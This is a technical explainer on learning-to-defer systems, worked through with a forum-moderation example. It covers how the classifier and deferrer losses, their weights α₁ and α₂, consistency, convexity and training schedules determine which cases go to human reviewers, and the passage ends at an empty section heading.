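# Joint training of a classifier and a deferral policy: how the loss weights divide decisions between model and human experts

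## The parts of a deferring system and the loss it should minimise

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system labels some cases itself and passes the rest to an *expert*, usually a human, though some experiments use a simulated human or a larger model. The system has two trained parts. The *classifier* predicts a label from the input, and the *deferrer* (many papers write "rejector" or "router") decides for each input whether to use that label or pass the case to the expert. Developers often train both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum of their losses, where a loss is a number that measures how badly a part performs. The weights affect what the classifier learns, how accurate the whole system is and how many cases go to people.

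The name "learning to defer" comes from *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), who were considering risk scores given to judges. The effect of even an excellent score depends on what the judge does with it, so they proposed training the model for the accuracy and fairness of the whole pipeline. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) introduced a training loss for tasks with any number of labels and proved that minimising it leads to the best decisions. Most later work on joint training with a single expert follows their formulation, according to *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024).

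### A moderation queue

An online forum, for example, might have to decide whether each post is offensive. A classifier assigns a probability to each of the two labels based on the post's text. A team of human reviewers backs up the classifier but is too small to read every post.

Suppose the deferrer leaves 800 of 1,000 posts with the classifier and sends the other 200 to the reviewers. *Coverage*, the share of cases the classifier answers, is 80%, and the human share is 20%. If the classifier gets 760 of its 800 right and the reviewers get 170 of their 200 right, *system accuracy* is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%.

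Classifier accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on which posts are counted. On the 800 posts it keeps, the classifier is right 95% of the time. If it would have got only 120 of the other 200 right, its accuracy on all posts is 88%. The seven-point difference comes entirely from the deferrer's choice of posts and does not measure how good the classifier is. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model can always raise its accuracy on the cases it keeps by answering only the ones it is most confident about, which lowers its coverage.

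When reviewers do better than the classifier on a post, it is often because they have information that is missing from the model's input. The post may refer to an event outside the platform, or the forum's policy may have changed last week. Punzi and colleagues give both as reasons why moderation is hard to automate fully. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the medical example of a radiologist who has the patient's records while the model has only the X-ray.

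The deferrer has to decide from the model's input alone, without the extra information available to the expert. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) argues that in most cases nobody can build an accurate simulation of the expert, because nobody knows how much the expert relies on that information. The deferrer can still learn which kinds of input the expert tends to get right. Experts also tend to get some kinds of input wrong, so the objective has to count their mistakes as well as the model's.

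### The system loss and the best rule

Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's label on input $x$, $m$ for the expert's answer and $y$ for the true label, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the deferrer passes the case on and 0 if it does not. Mozannar and Sontag define the system loss as

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

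where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. The classifier's error counts where the classifier answers, and the expert's error counts where the case goes to the expert. A silly label on a post that a reviewer handles costs nothing. The loss is just one minus system accuracy, so for the queue above it is 0.07 (40 classifier errors and 30 reviewer errors per 1,000 posts). Training can change only $h$ and $r$. The expert comes as given.

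The best possible rule follows in a few lines. If $h$ and $r$ can be any functions at all, then the decision on one input places no restriction on the decision on another, and it is enough to minimise the expected loss separately at each $x$. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that the true label is $k$ given $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right given $x$. Answering with label $k$ has an expected loss of $1-\eta_k(x)$, which is lowest for the most probable label. Deferring has an expected loss of $1-q(x)$. So the system should defer exactly when

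$$q(x)\;\geq\;\max_k \eta_k(x),$$

that is, when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's top label (on a tie either choice is equally good).

Suppose post A is a joke about something in the news. Its top label has probability 0.80, and reviewers get posts like this right 95% of the time. Post B is in a slang that reviewers often misread. Its top label has probability 0.65, and reviewers are right 55% of the time. The rule sends A to the reviewers and leaves B to the model.

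| Who answers | Expected error, A | Expected error, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reviewers, B: classifier | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Reviewers answer both | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Classifier answers both | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| A: classifier, B: reviewers | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.325 |

The best rule defers to the human the post on which the classifier is *more* confident. Madras and colleagues make the same point with a skin cancer detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these melanomas, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

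On the posts it keeps, the ideal classifier picks the most probable label, as it would if no expert existed. Adapting the classifier to the reviewers through joint training therefore helps only when the classifier is too simple, or has seen too little data, to predict well on every post.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than learning to defer. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some smudged or badly printed. Chow derived the best decision rule for either of two goals, which were to minimise the expected loss when each kind of outcome has a preassigned loss, or to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate.

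The modern version of the cost criterion is due to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*. A wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting a case costs a fixed amount $c$, whoever picks the case up:

$$\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+c\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}.$$

By the same case-by-case argument, answering has an expected loss of $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$ and rejecting has a loss of $c$, so the system should reject when the top label's probability is at most $1-c$. This is usually called Chow's rule. With two labels, there is a trade-off only when $c$ is strictly between 0 and ½. At $c=0$ the system can reject everything without loss, and at ½ or above rejecting never helps, because random guessing has an expected loss of ½.

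With $c=0.25$, the threshold is 0.75, so post A (0.80) stays with the classifier and post B (0.65) goes to the reviewers. This is the bottom row of the table and the worst of the four options. A better $c$ helps only partly, because any rule that uses only the classifier's confidence must send B whenever it sends A. The lowest loss such a rule can reach here is 0.25, by sending both.

Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert has the same expected loss on every input, the two objectives coincide once the fixed penalty is adjusted by that loss. A fixed penalty is therefore adequate when whoever receives the deferred cases performs equally well on all of them, but human reviewers' performance generally varies from case to case.

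Cortes and colleagues also gave deferral systems their two-part form by learning a separate rejection function at the same time as the classifier. Earlier methods mostly rejected a case when the classifier's own score was close to its decision boundary. That works if the classifier is the ideal one, but if it comes from a restricted family, such as classifiers with straight-line boundaries, the cases worth rejecting may lie away from its boundary. In their one-dimensional example, the best classifier splits the line at one point, but the region to reject is everything below a different point, so no band around the split matches that region.

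Chow's rule and the deferral rule both need true probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. The problem is arguably worse for deferral, because it compares two estimates, and the estimate of how often reviewers are right on a given kind of post usually comes from far fewer examples than the label probabilities do.

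### Surrogate losses and consistency

Gradient descent can't minimise the system loss directly because that loss counts errors. A tiny change to one parameter usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and when a decision does change, the loss jumps. The standard remedy is to minimise a smooth function instead, called a *surrogate loss*. For ordinary classification, the usual surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label.

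For deferral, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one extra label. The network outputs probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the real labels and $p_\perp$ for deferring, all summing to one, and the loss on an example is

$$-\log p_y\;-\;\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp .$$

The first term raises the output for the true label, and the second raises the output for "defer", but only on examples that the expert got right. Setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives $p_k=\eta_k/(1+q)$ and $p_\perp=q/(1+q)$. The outputs share a denominator, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when $q$ is larger than the largest $\eta_k$, which matches the best rule. For post A, the ideal outputs are about 0.41 and 0.10 for the two labels and 0.49 for deferring, so the system defers. For post B, they are 0.42, 0.23 and 0.35, so the classifier keeps the post.

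A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also gives the best decisions under the true loss. Some proofs also bound how far the true loss can be above its minimum when the surrogate is not fully minimised. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound for a related setting in which all the models learn together with the router. For $T$ models and $K$ labels, the gap between error plus cost and its minimum is at most $T(K-1)$ times the same gap for the surrogate. With two models and two labels the factor is 2, so a surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees error plus cost within 0.02 of the best achievable.

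This guarantee assumes that the model can represent all possible functions, which real networks can't. Within a restricted family, minimising a consistent surrogate may still produce a poor pair of classifier and deferral policy, even when the family contains a pair that makes no errors. Losses that avoid this failure have a separate guarantee called realizable consistency. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts that the 2020 loss of Mozannar and Sontag lacked it, and that a 2023 replacement had it but came without a proof of ordinary consistency. Liu and colleagues report that later work found surrogates with both guarantees. Neither guarantee covers training with limited data or an optimiser that stops early.

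### Training weights and prices

Papers in this field multiply and add numbers to their losses for two quite different reasons, and the word "weight" gets used for both.

People's time is expensive, which is usually expressed as a *deferral cost* $c$, in units of one classification error. The expert's term in the system loss becomes $\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}+c$, and the best rule is then to defer when $q(x)-c\geq\max_k\eta_k(x)$. On post A, the reviewers' probability of being right is 0.15 higher than the classifier's, so the post still goes to them at $c=0.10$ but stays with the classifier at $c=0.20$. In the second case, the system gives up some accuracy to save a reviewer's time. More data or a bigger network wouldn't reverse this, because the deferral cost changes which decision is best.

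Fees aren't always comparable between papers, either. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) rescales the expert's total cost to at most one. A wrong expert then incurs the same loss as a wrong classifier, and the fee $\beta$ affects the loss only when the expert is right, making it $\beta/(1+\beta)$. It follows that the rule is to defer when $q/(1+\beta)$ is at least the top label's probability. With a fee of 0.17, post A goes to the reviewers under this version (0.95/1.17 ≈ 0.81) but stays with the classifier under the additive one (0.95 − 0.17 = 0.78).

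The other reason is to control how hard training fits each part. The classifier weight α₁ and deferrer weight α₂ in the joint objective of Keswani and colleagues serve this purpose. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives a particularly clear example. In its loss, one term fits the label probabilities, further terms fit each expert's chance of being right, and a weight multiplies the expert terms. Each term reaches its minimum at the true probabilities, so any positive weight leaves the ideal solution and the resulting decisions unchanged. The weight influences which errors remain when the model can't reach all those minima together, because the parts share layers, the network is small, the data are limited or training stops early.

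In the objective of Keswani and colleagues, however, the classifier's output also enters the deferrer's loss, and Charusaie and colleagues note that this weighted sum is not a consistent surrogate. There is therefore no general guarantee that α₁ and α₂ leave the ideal decisions unchanged. Even so, neither weight is a price like $c$, which a forum can work out from reviewers' wages and the harm done by a wrong decision. α₂ has no meaning outside the training run. If the reviewers are overloaded, the forum should raise $c$. Changing α₂ may well change their caseload too, but the objective alone does not determine whether it rises or falls.

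## The weighted sum of classifier loss and deferrer loss

Keswani and colleagues use a weighted sum of two losses, with weights α₁ and α₂. One loss measures the classifier on its own. The other measures a vote among the classifier and all the experts, whose weights the deferrer sets. The classifier's output enters both losses, so α₁ and α₂ affect how fast the classifier learns, how much it adapts to the experts and, in some cases, whose answer the system uses.

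### The objective in full

Take a task with two labels, such as the moderation queue, where 1 means offensive and 0 means acceptable. For a post $x$, the classifier outputs $f(x)$, the probability it gives to label 1. There are $J$ reviewers, and reviewer $j$ casts a vote $m_j$ of 0 or 1. The deferrer receives only $x$ and outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each voter: $w_0(x)$ for the classifier and $w_1(x),\dots,w_J(x)$ for the reviewers. To keep these apart from α₁ and α₂, call them *voting weights*. They give a score $s$ and a combined prediction $\hat y$, which is the system's probability for label 1:

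$$s=w_0(x)\,f(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j(x)\,m_j,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(s)=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{1-s}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a shifted sigmoid, the ordinary sigmoid applied to $2s-1$. It equals ½ at a score of ½, halfway between a full vote for 0 and a full vote for 1, instead of at a score of 0. The system answers 1 when $\hat y$ is above ½. If nobody votes 1, $\hat y$ is 0.27, and a single voter with a voting weight of 1 can raise it only to 0.73.

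The objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\;-\;\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\hat y+(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\,\big],$$

where the classifier loss $\ell$ can be any convex loss. The experiments use log-loss, the two-label form of cross-entropy, which is $-\log f$ when the true label is 1 and $-\log(1-f)$ when it is 0. The second term is the same log-loss applied to the combined prediction. Variants add a penalty on expert use or compute one such sum for each demographic group.

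Only the ratio of α₁ to α₂ affects where the minimum lies. Doubling both weights doubles every gradient, which under plain gradient descent is the same as doubling the learning rate. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) uses a single weight, α, on the deferrer loss, which corresponds to α₂/α₁ here.

Suppose a post is offensive ($y=1$) and the only reviewer votes 1. The classifier outputs 0.4, so it would misclassify the post on its own. The voting weights are 0.6 for the reviewer and 0.3 for the classifier, which gives a score of $0.6\times1+0.3\times0.4=0.72$. The combined prediction is 0.61, so the system classifies the post correctly. The classifier loss is 0.92 and the deferrer loss is 0.50.

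### How votes change the voting weights

Gradient descent moves each quantity in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the derivative. When $y=1$, the deferrer loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{1-2s})$, and its derivative with respect to the score is $-2(1-\hat y)$. When $y=0$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{2s-1})$ and the derivative is $2\hat y$. Both cases fit the formula $2(\hat y-y)$, twice the error of the combined prediction. The chain rule then gives

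$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_j}=2\alpha_2(\hat y-y)\,m_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_0}=2\alpha_2(\hat y-y)\,f .$$

On the example post with α₂ = 1, the derivative is −0.78 for the reviewer's voting weight and −0.31 for the classifier's. Because both derivatives are negative, gradient descent raises both weights, but it raises the reviewer's about two and a half times as fast.

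Gradient descent rewards the more accurate experts, as Keswani and colleagues conclude, but only relative to the less accurate ones, because a vote of 0 makes the derivative zero whatever the true label is. Reviewers who vote 1 gain weight if the post is offensive and lose weight if it is acceptable. Reviewers who vote 0 keep the weight they had, whether they missed an offensive post or correctly passed an acceptable one.

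This hardly affects the weighted vote itself, since a vote of 0 adds nothing to the score at any weight. It matters more when the system uses the weights to choose reviewers, as in the sparse version of the method, which draws a small committee with probabilities proportional to the voting weights. Suppose nearly every post in a gardening section is acceptable and one reviewer passes them all. That reviewer is almost always right, but none of those posts raises the reviewer's voting weight.

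The version for more than two labels doesn't have this gap. It computes a score for each label by adding up the weights of the votes for it, then turns the scores into probabilities $\hat y_k$ that sum to one. The derivative for a reviewer who votes for label $k$ is $\alpha_2(\hat y_k-\mathbb 1\{k=y\})$. This is negative for every correct vote and positive for every wrong one, so a correct vote for "acceptable" now counts. A developer can also use this version with two labels.

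Making the voting weights sum to one, as Keswani and colleagues do in the 2022 paper, also works. The score is then a weighted average of the votes. If a softmax layer (which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one) produces the weights, descent changes the number behind voter $j$'s share in proportion to

$$2\alpha_2\,(y-\hat y)\,w_j\,(m_j-s).$$

For a reviewer who votes 0, $m_j-s$ is negative, so the reviewer loses weight on an offensive post and gains weight on an acceptable one. In the example, a second reviewer has the remaining weight of 0.1 and votes 0. This reviewer gets no update under the original form, but under the softmax form, the softmax input for the reviewer's weight falls by 0.06 times the learning rate.

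### Two sources of training for the classifier

The classifier's output appears in its own loss and in the combined prediction, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f}=\alpha_1\,\ell'(f)+2\alpha_2\,w_0\,(\hat y-y),$$

where $\ell'(f)$ is $-1/f$ when $y=1$ and $1/(1-f)$ when $y=0$. The second part contains the factor $w_0$, the voting weight of the classifier. On the example post, the classifier's own log-loss contributes $-1/0.4=-2.5$. The deferrer loss contributes $2\times0.3\times(0.61-1)$, or about −0.24.

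| α₁ | α₂ | Classifier loss, on $f$ | Deferrer loss, on $f$ | Total on $f$ | Total on reviewer's voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.50 | −0.24 | −2.74 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | −5.00 | −0.24 | −5.24 | −0.78 |
| 1 | 10 | −2.50 | −2.35 | −4.85 | −7.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.78 |

With equal loss weights, the team's performance accounts for less than a tenth of the pull on the classifier. The two parts would match on this post only if α₂ were nearly eleven times α₁. Raising α₂ that far also makes the reviewer's voting weight grow ten times as fast (last column), so more of the vote moves to the reviewer before the classifier has had time to improve.

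A classifier with a low voting weight learns very little from the deferrer loss. If its voting weight on the example post were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the contribution would fall from −0.24 to about −0.03. Keswani and colleagues point out that setting α₁ = 0 would still train both parts together, because the classifier is one of the voters, but possibly slowly. The classifier's early predictions are close to random, so the deferrer gives it a low voting weight, which slows its learning. This is the main reason for having a separate classifier loss and for using schedules that give the classifier a head start.

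Low voting weights occur in practice. In the moderation experiment with 20 simulated reviewers, the classifier received about 5% of the total voting weight on an average post. Equal weights for all 21 voters would have given it 4.8%.

The classifier's output layer also weakens the training signal from the deferrer loss. A network usually produces $f$ by applying a sigmoid to an unbounded number, which multiplies both parts of the gradient by $f(1-f)$ during backpropagation. In the classifier loss's gradient, this factor cancels the $1/f$ and leaves $-(1-f)$, which is close to −1 when the classifier is confidently wrong. The factor remains in the deferrer loss's gradient. If the classifier in the example output 0.01 instead of 0.4, its own loss would contribute −0.99 to the gradient at the sigmoid's input, and the deferrer loss about −0.003. With α₁ = 0, a confidently wrong classifier would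 therefore barely learn from its mistake.

The deferrer loss includes information about the experts, which the classifier loss lacks. If the reviewer in the example had wrongly voted 0, the combined prediction would have been worse, and the deferrer loss would have contributed −0.41 to the classifier's gradient instead of −0.24. The classifier loss contributes −2.5 in both cases. The classifier therefore gets a stronger gradient on posts that the reviewer gets wrong, which is how it adapts to the reviewer.

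A large α₁ therefore weakens the classifier's adaptation to the reviewer. At α₁ = 0, the gradient on the classifier is 74% larger when the reviewer is wrong than when the reviewer is right. The difference falls to 36% at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and to 6% at equal weights. These percentages come from one example with one set of voting weights, but the difference generally shrinks as α₁ grows relative to α₂, because the classifier loss adds the same amount to the gradient whatever the reviewers do.

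### Whether the objective is convex

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Gradient descent on a convex loss can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest one. Keswani and colleagues state that their objective is convex in the classifier and the deferrer, and their proof checks each with the other held fixed. They then use convexity to derive a convergence bound. Let $M=J+1$ be the number of voters, $\delta$ the distance from the starting classifier to the best one, and $B$ a bound on how fast the gradient of the classifier loss changes. The theorem says that gradient descent, with voting weights moved back to the nearest allowed value whenever they leave the range from 0 to 1, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss after a number of steps proportional to

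$$\frac{(B+M)(\delta^2+M)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The standard result behind this bound requires joint convexity in all variables, which is stronger than convexity in each part separately. The objective isn't jointly convex because the score contains the product $w_0f$. A product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, but when both vary, it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

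The deferrer loss alone is enough to show this. For an offensive post on which no reviewer votes 1, the loss is 1.31 when $f$ and $w_0$ are both 0 and 0.31 when both are 1, an average of 0.81. At the midpoint, where both are ½, a convex function could be at most 0.81, but the deferrer loss is 0.97.

Adding the classifier loss helps, since it curves upwards in $f$. How much it helps depends on α₁. Write $g(s)=\log(1+e^{1-2s})$ for the deferrer loss on this post. The matrix of second derivatives with respect to $f$ and $w_0$ is

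$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1/f^2+\alpha_2\,g''w_0^2 & \alpha_2\,(g''fw_0+g')\\[2pt] \alpha_2\,(g''fw_0+g') & \alpha_2\,g''f^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A function is convex around a point only if this matrix has no negative eigenvalue there. For a two-by-two matrix with positive diagonal entries, that means the determinant must not be negative. At $f=w_0=½$ the score is ¼, which gives $g'=-1.245$ and $g''=0.940$. With α₂ = 1, the two settings of α₁ give

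$$\alpha_1=1:\ \begin{pmatrix}4.235&-1.010\\-1.010&0.235\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha_1=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}8.235&-1.010\\-1.010&0.235\end{pmatrix}.$$

At equal loss weights the determinant is −0.02, so the objective isn't convex at this point. Doubling α₁ raises the determinant to 0.92 and makes the objective convex there. The switch happens at an α₁ of about 1.03.

The off-diagonal entry, −1.010, causes the trouble. It is the sum of $g''fw_0 = 0.235$ and $g' = -1.245$. The $g'$ term comes from the product rule, since changing $f$ also changes how much the loss responds to $w_0$. The formula for this mixed derivative in the appendix of Keswani and colleagues omits $g'$.

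Doubling α₁ fixes the non-convexity at one point, but not in general. For an acceptable post with a classifier output of 0.1, a voting weight of ½ and again no reviewer voting 1, α₁ would have to be about 38 times α₂. The required ratio grows without limit as the output approaches 0, so no fixed pair of loss weights makes the whole objective convex.

The practical effect is probably modest, because the moderation experiments use small neural networks for both parts, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters even when it is convex in its outputs. But the argument does mean that training is not guaranteed to end near the best solution regardless of where it starts. For example, with α₁ = 0 and a classifier voting weight of 0, the classifier gets no gradient, and while it is untrained, raising its voting weight does little to reduce the deferrer loss. A positive α₁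 gets training out of this state because the classifier then learns regardless of its voting weight.

### The consistency objection

Charusaie and colleagues point out that the weighted sum is also not a consistent surrogate. Some of the system's wrong decisions may therefore remain no matter how much data, network capacity and training time the forum adds.

A small case shows how this happens. Suppose that on some kind of post both labels are equally likely given the text, and that a single reviewer is right 60% of the time whichever label is true. The post should go to the reviewer. Let the voting weights sum to one, with $w$ for the reviewer and $1-w$ for the classifier. The best classifier output is ½, so $2s-1$ equals $w$ when the reviewer votes 1 and $-w$ when the reviewer votes 0. The expected deferrer loss is

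$$0.6\log(1+e^{-w})+0.4\log(1+e^{w}),$$

which is lowest at $w=\log 1.5\approx0.41$. The classifier gets the other 0.59, although it is only guessing. If the system gives each post to the voter with the larger weight, it keeps this one and is right half the time. If it draws one voter at random according to the weights, it is right 54% of the time. No choice of α₁ and α₂ changes this result.

One reply is that the method was built for a different task. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that Keswani and colleagues allow any group of experts to share a decision, with or without the classifier, while in the standard problem exactly one decider handles each case. The reply works for the post above. In a weighted vote, a classifier output of ½ favours neither label, so the reviewer's vote decides the label and the system is right 60% of the time,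 the best it can do.

It doesn't always work, though. For post A from the previous section, the top label (label 1) has a probability of 0.80. If the reviewer gets such posts right only 78% of the time, again whichever label is true, even a perfect way of combining the model and the reviewer would always answer with label 1 and be right 80% of the time. The table gives the minimum of the objective for two settings of the loss weights, with voting weights that sum to one.

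| α₁ | α₂ | Classifier output | Classifier's voting weight | Reviewer's voting weight | Whose answer wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Reviewer's | 78% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Classifier's | 80% |

The reviewer votes 0 or 1, while the classifier's vote is a probability. The classifier loss keeps that probability close to the true value of 0.80, so the deferrer loss gives the classifier's vote less value than the reviewer's. Without the classifier loss, the output rises to 1 and the classifier's vote is as strong as the reviewer's. This improves the decision, but the output no longer reflects the true probability. So α₁ and α₂ can change which decision the objective favours, even with ideal training. In this example, the difference is only two points of accuracy on one kind of post, and nobody seems to have measured how often such posts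 occur in real data.

Consistency may guarantee little for networks that can't represent the best rule, as Mozannar and Sontag concede. They also analyse an older loss that multiplies the classifier's loss by the weight the deferrer gives the classifier. That loss is inconsistent and not jointly convex in the classifier and deferrer. For linear models and neural networks, however, it has realizable consistency, a separate guarantee that applies when the model family contains a classifier and deferrer that together make no errors.

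In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a system trained with the older loss still learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images went to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training favoured leaving every image to the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the failure to inconsistency, but overfitting seems to be at least part of the cause. The weighted sum of Keswani and colleagues could have the same problem, since a classifier that has memorised its training labels votes correctly on every example used to train the deferrer.

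In a more direct comparison, Verma and colleagues trained systems with 2 to 10 simulated experts on images of skin lesions, images of galaxies and hate speech, using two consistent losses and an inconsistent one. The inconsistent loss, from an earlier paper by Hemmer and colleagues, takes the logarithm of a weighted mixture of the votes, so it is closely related to the deferrer loss here. On skin lesions and galaxies, accuracy with this loss fell below that of a single classifier with no experts. So did accuracy with one of the consistent losses, the extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts. Accuracy with the other consistent loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and each expert, never fell below the single classifier's. On hate speech, the task closest to the forum's, all three losses did about equally well.

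These results don't test the α₁, α₂ objective itself, but they suggest that consistency is neither enough for good accuracy nor always necessary for it. It is still worth having when it comes free. If the forum sends each post to exactly one decider, it can use the extended loss of Verma and colleagues, which gives every expert a "defer" output of its own:

$$-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb 1\{m_j=y\}\log p_{\perp,j}.$$

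At its minimum, this loss handles both problem posts correctly. On the coin-flip post, the outputs are 0.31 for each label and 0.38 for deferring, so the post goes to the reviewer. On the altered post A, they are 0.45 for the top label and 0.44 for deferring, so the classifier labels it. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) generalises the construction to other classification losses and to deferral costs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives losses with both ordinary and realizable consistency for staged training, where the deferrer learns to route cases among fixed predictors.

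## Changing the weights during training

The loss weights α₁ and α₂ can change during training. Keswani and colleagues suggest four ways to set them: keep both constant, set α₁ to zero, start α₂ at zero and raise it, or switch α₂ on only for examples that the classifier gets wrong. The settings differ mostly in what the classifier and the deferral policy learn from in the first few steps, when the classifier is still close to guessing.

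### Constant weights and α₁ = 0

If the loss weights are constant, training minimises the same objective throughout. This is a problem because the deferrer starts fitting its voting weights before the classifier has learned anything.

Suppose half of the forum's posts are offensive, a single reviewer is right 90% of the time on either label, and the untrained classifier outputs 0.5 for every post. Both voting weights start at 0.5, and α₂ is 1. Averaged over posts, gradient descent at first raises the reviewer's voting weight at a rate of 0.28 times the learning rate and leaves the classifier's unchanged. As the reviewer's weight grows, the classifier's starts to fall. If the reviewer's weight is at its maximum of 1 and the classifier's is still 0.5, the classifier's falls at a rate of 0.10 times the learning rate. If the classifier never improved, the deferrer loss would be lowest with a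 voting weight of 1 for the reviewer and 0 for the classifier.

That is a reasonable response to a classifier that guesses, but with α₁ = 0 it can become permanent, because the classifier's only gradient shrinks along with its voting weight.

With a positive α₁, the classifier improves even while its voting weight is 0. Once it outputs 0.9 for offensive posts and 0.1 for acceptable ones, gradient descent raises its voting weight from 0 again, at a rate of 0.25. The early failure is therefore probably temporary if the loss weights are constant and positive, although a neural network that has learned to give the classifier no weight may take a while to unlearn this.

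A similar failure occurs with the reject option. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network that must answer a set share of cases and may reject the rest. If the network is trained only on that goal, it focuses on part of the training set before it has learned accurate basic features, and it tends to overfit to the wrong part. To prevent this, *SelectiveNet* adds an extra output that is trained on every example, much as the classifier is here. The selective loss and the extra output's loss each had a constant, untuned weight of 0.5 in all the experiments. A very small weight on the selective loss gave poor results, so the loss that covers every example can also be weighted too heavily.

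### The head start

The third setting gives the classifier a head start. It keeps α₁ at 1 and sets

$$\alpha_2 = 1-t^{-c},$$

where $t$ is the number of the training step. The exponent $c$ is a positive constant and has nothing to do with the deferral cost. A smaller exponent gives a longer head start, and α₂ reaches one half at step $2^{1/c}$.

| Training step | α₂, exponent 0.1 | α₂, exponent 0.5 | α₂, exponent 1 |
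|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

At step 1 the deferrer gets no update, and the classifier learns only from its own loss. The voting weights begin to change over the next steps, but by then the deferrer is responding to a classifier that has learned something. Late in training, the objective is almost the same as with constant equal weights.

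Keswani and colleagues used an exponent of 0.5 in their moderation experiment, inspired by work on adaptive learning rates. Training ran for 100 steps of 200 posts each, and the classifier had seen only 600 posts before α₂ reached one half. Over the whole run, the values of α₂ add up to about 81, compared with 100 for a constant α₂ of 1. This short head start may be enough for a two-layer network that starts from pre-trained word vectors, but a larger model would probably need longer. Keswani and colleagues don't report the same experiment with constant weights, so their results don't show how much the schedule helped.

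*Joint Training for Selective Prediction* (Li and Passonneau, 2024) gives the classifier a longer head start, switches abruptly between training stages, and warms up the deferrer too. The system grades students' written answers to science questions and treats the human grader as always right. Li and Passonneau train the classifier alone for ten epochs (passes through the training data), freeze it for another ten while the deferrer learns to predict the classifier's mistakes, and then train both together. The deferrer therefore enters joint training already fitted to a competent classifier, whereas under the schedule of Keswani and colleagues it starts untrained. Li and Passonneau say they found by experiment that each part needs its own warm-up, but they publish no comparison with training without these warm-ups.

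Another option is to change the penalty for expert use over time. In a moderation experiment in their 2022 paper, Keswani and colleagues set λ, the multiplier on this penalty, to $t/100$ at training step $t$. The penalty is close to zero in the first steps, when the classifier is weak. By step 5, λ reaches 0.05, the constant value in the earlier moderation experiment, and by step 100 it is 1, which pushes the voting weights towards the classifier. This schedule suits a system like theirs, which gets its training labels from the same reviewers and so depends on them most at the start. Unlike a temporary change in α₂, it leaves the multiplier higher at the end of training than at the beginning.

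The 2022 paper also has a result on how gradual a handover should be. Both of its methods begin with prior information about which expert suits which kind of case. One uses this information only to set the deferrer's starting point. The other keeps mixing the prior into the voting weights, with a share of $500/(t+500)$, where $t$ here counts cases, so the prior still has a quarter of the weight after 1,500 cases. On an artificial task with two clusters of points, the first method reached 92% accuracy in one run, while the gradual one peaked at about 75%. Keswani and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller updates to the deferrer. A schedule that keeps α₂ low for too long could slow the deferrer in the same way, but they didn't test this.

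### What a long head start costs

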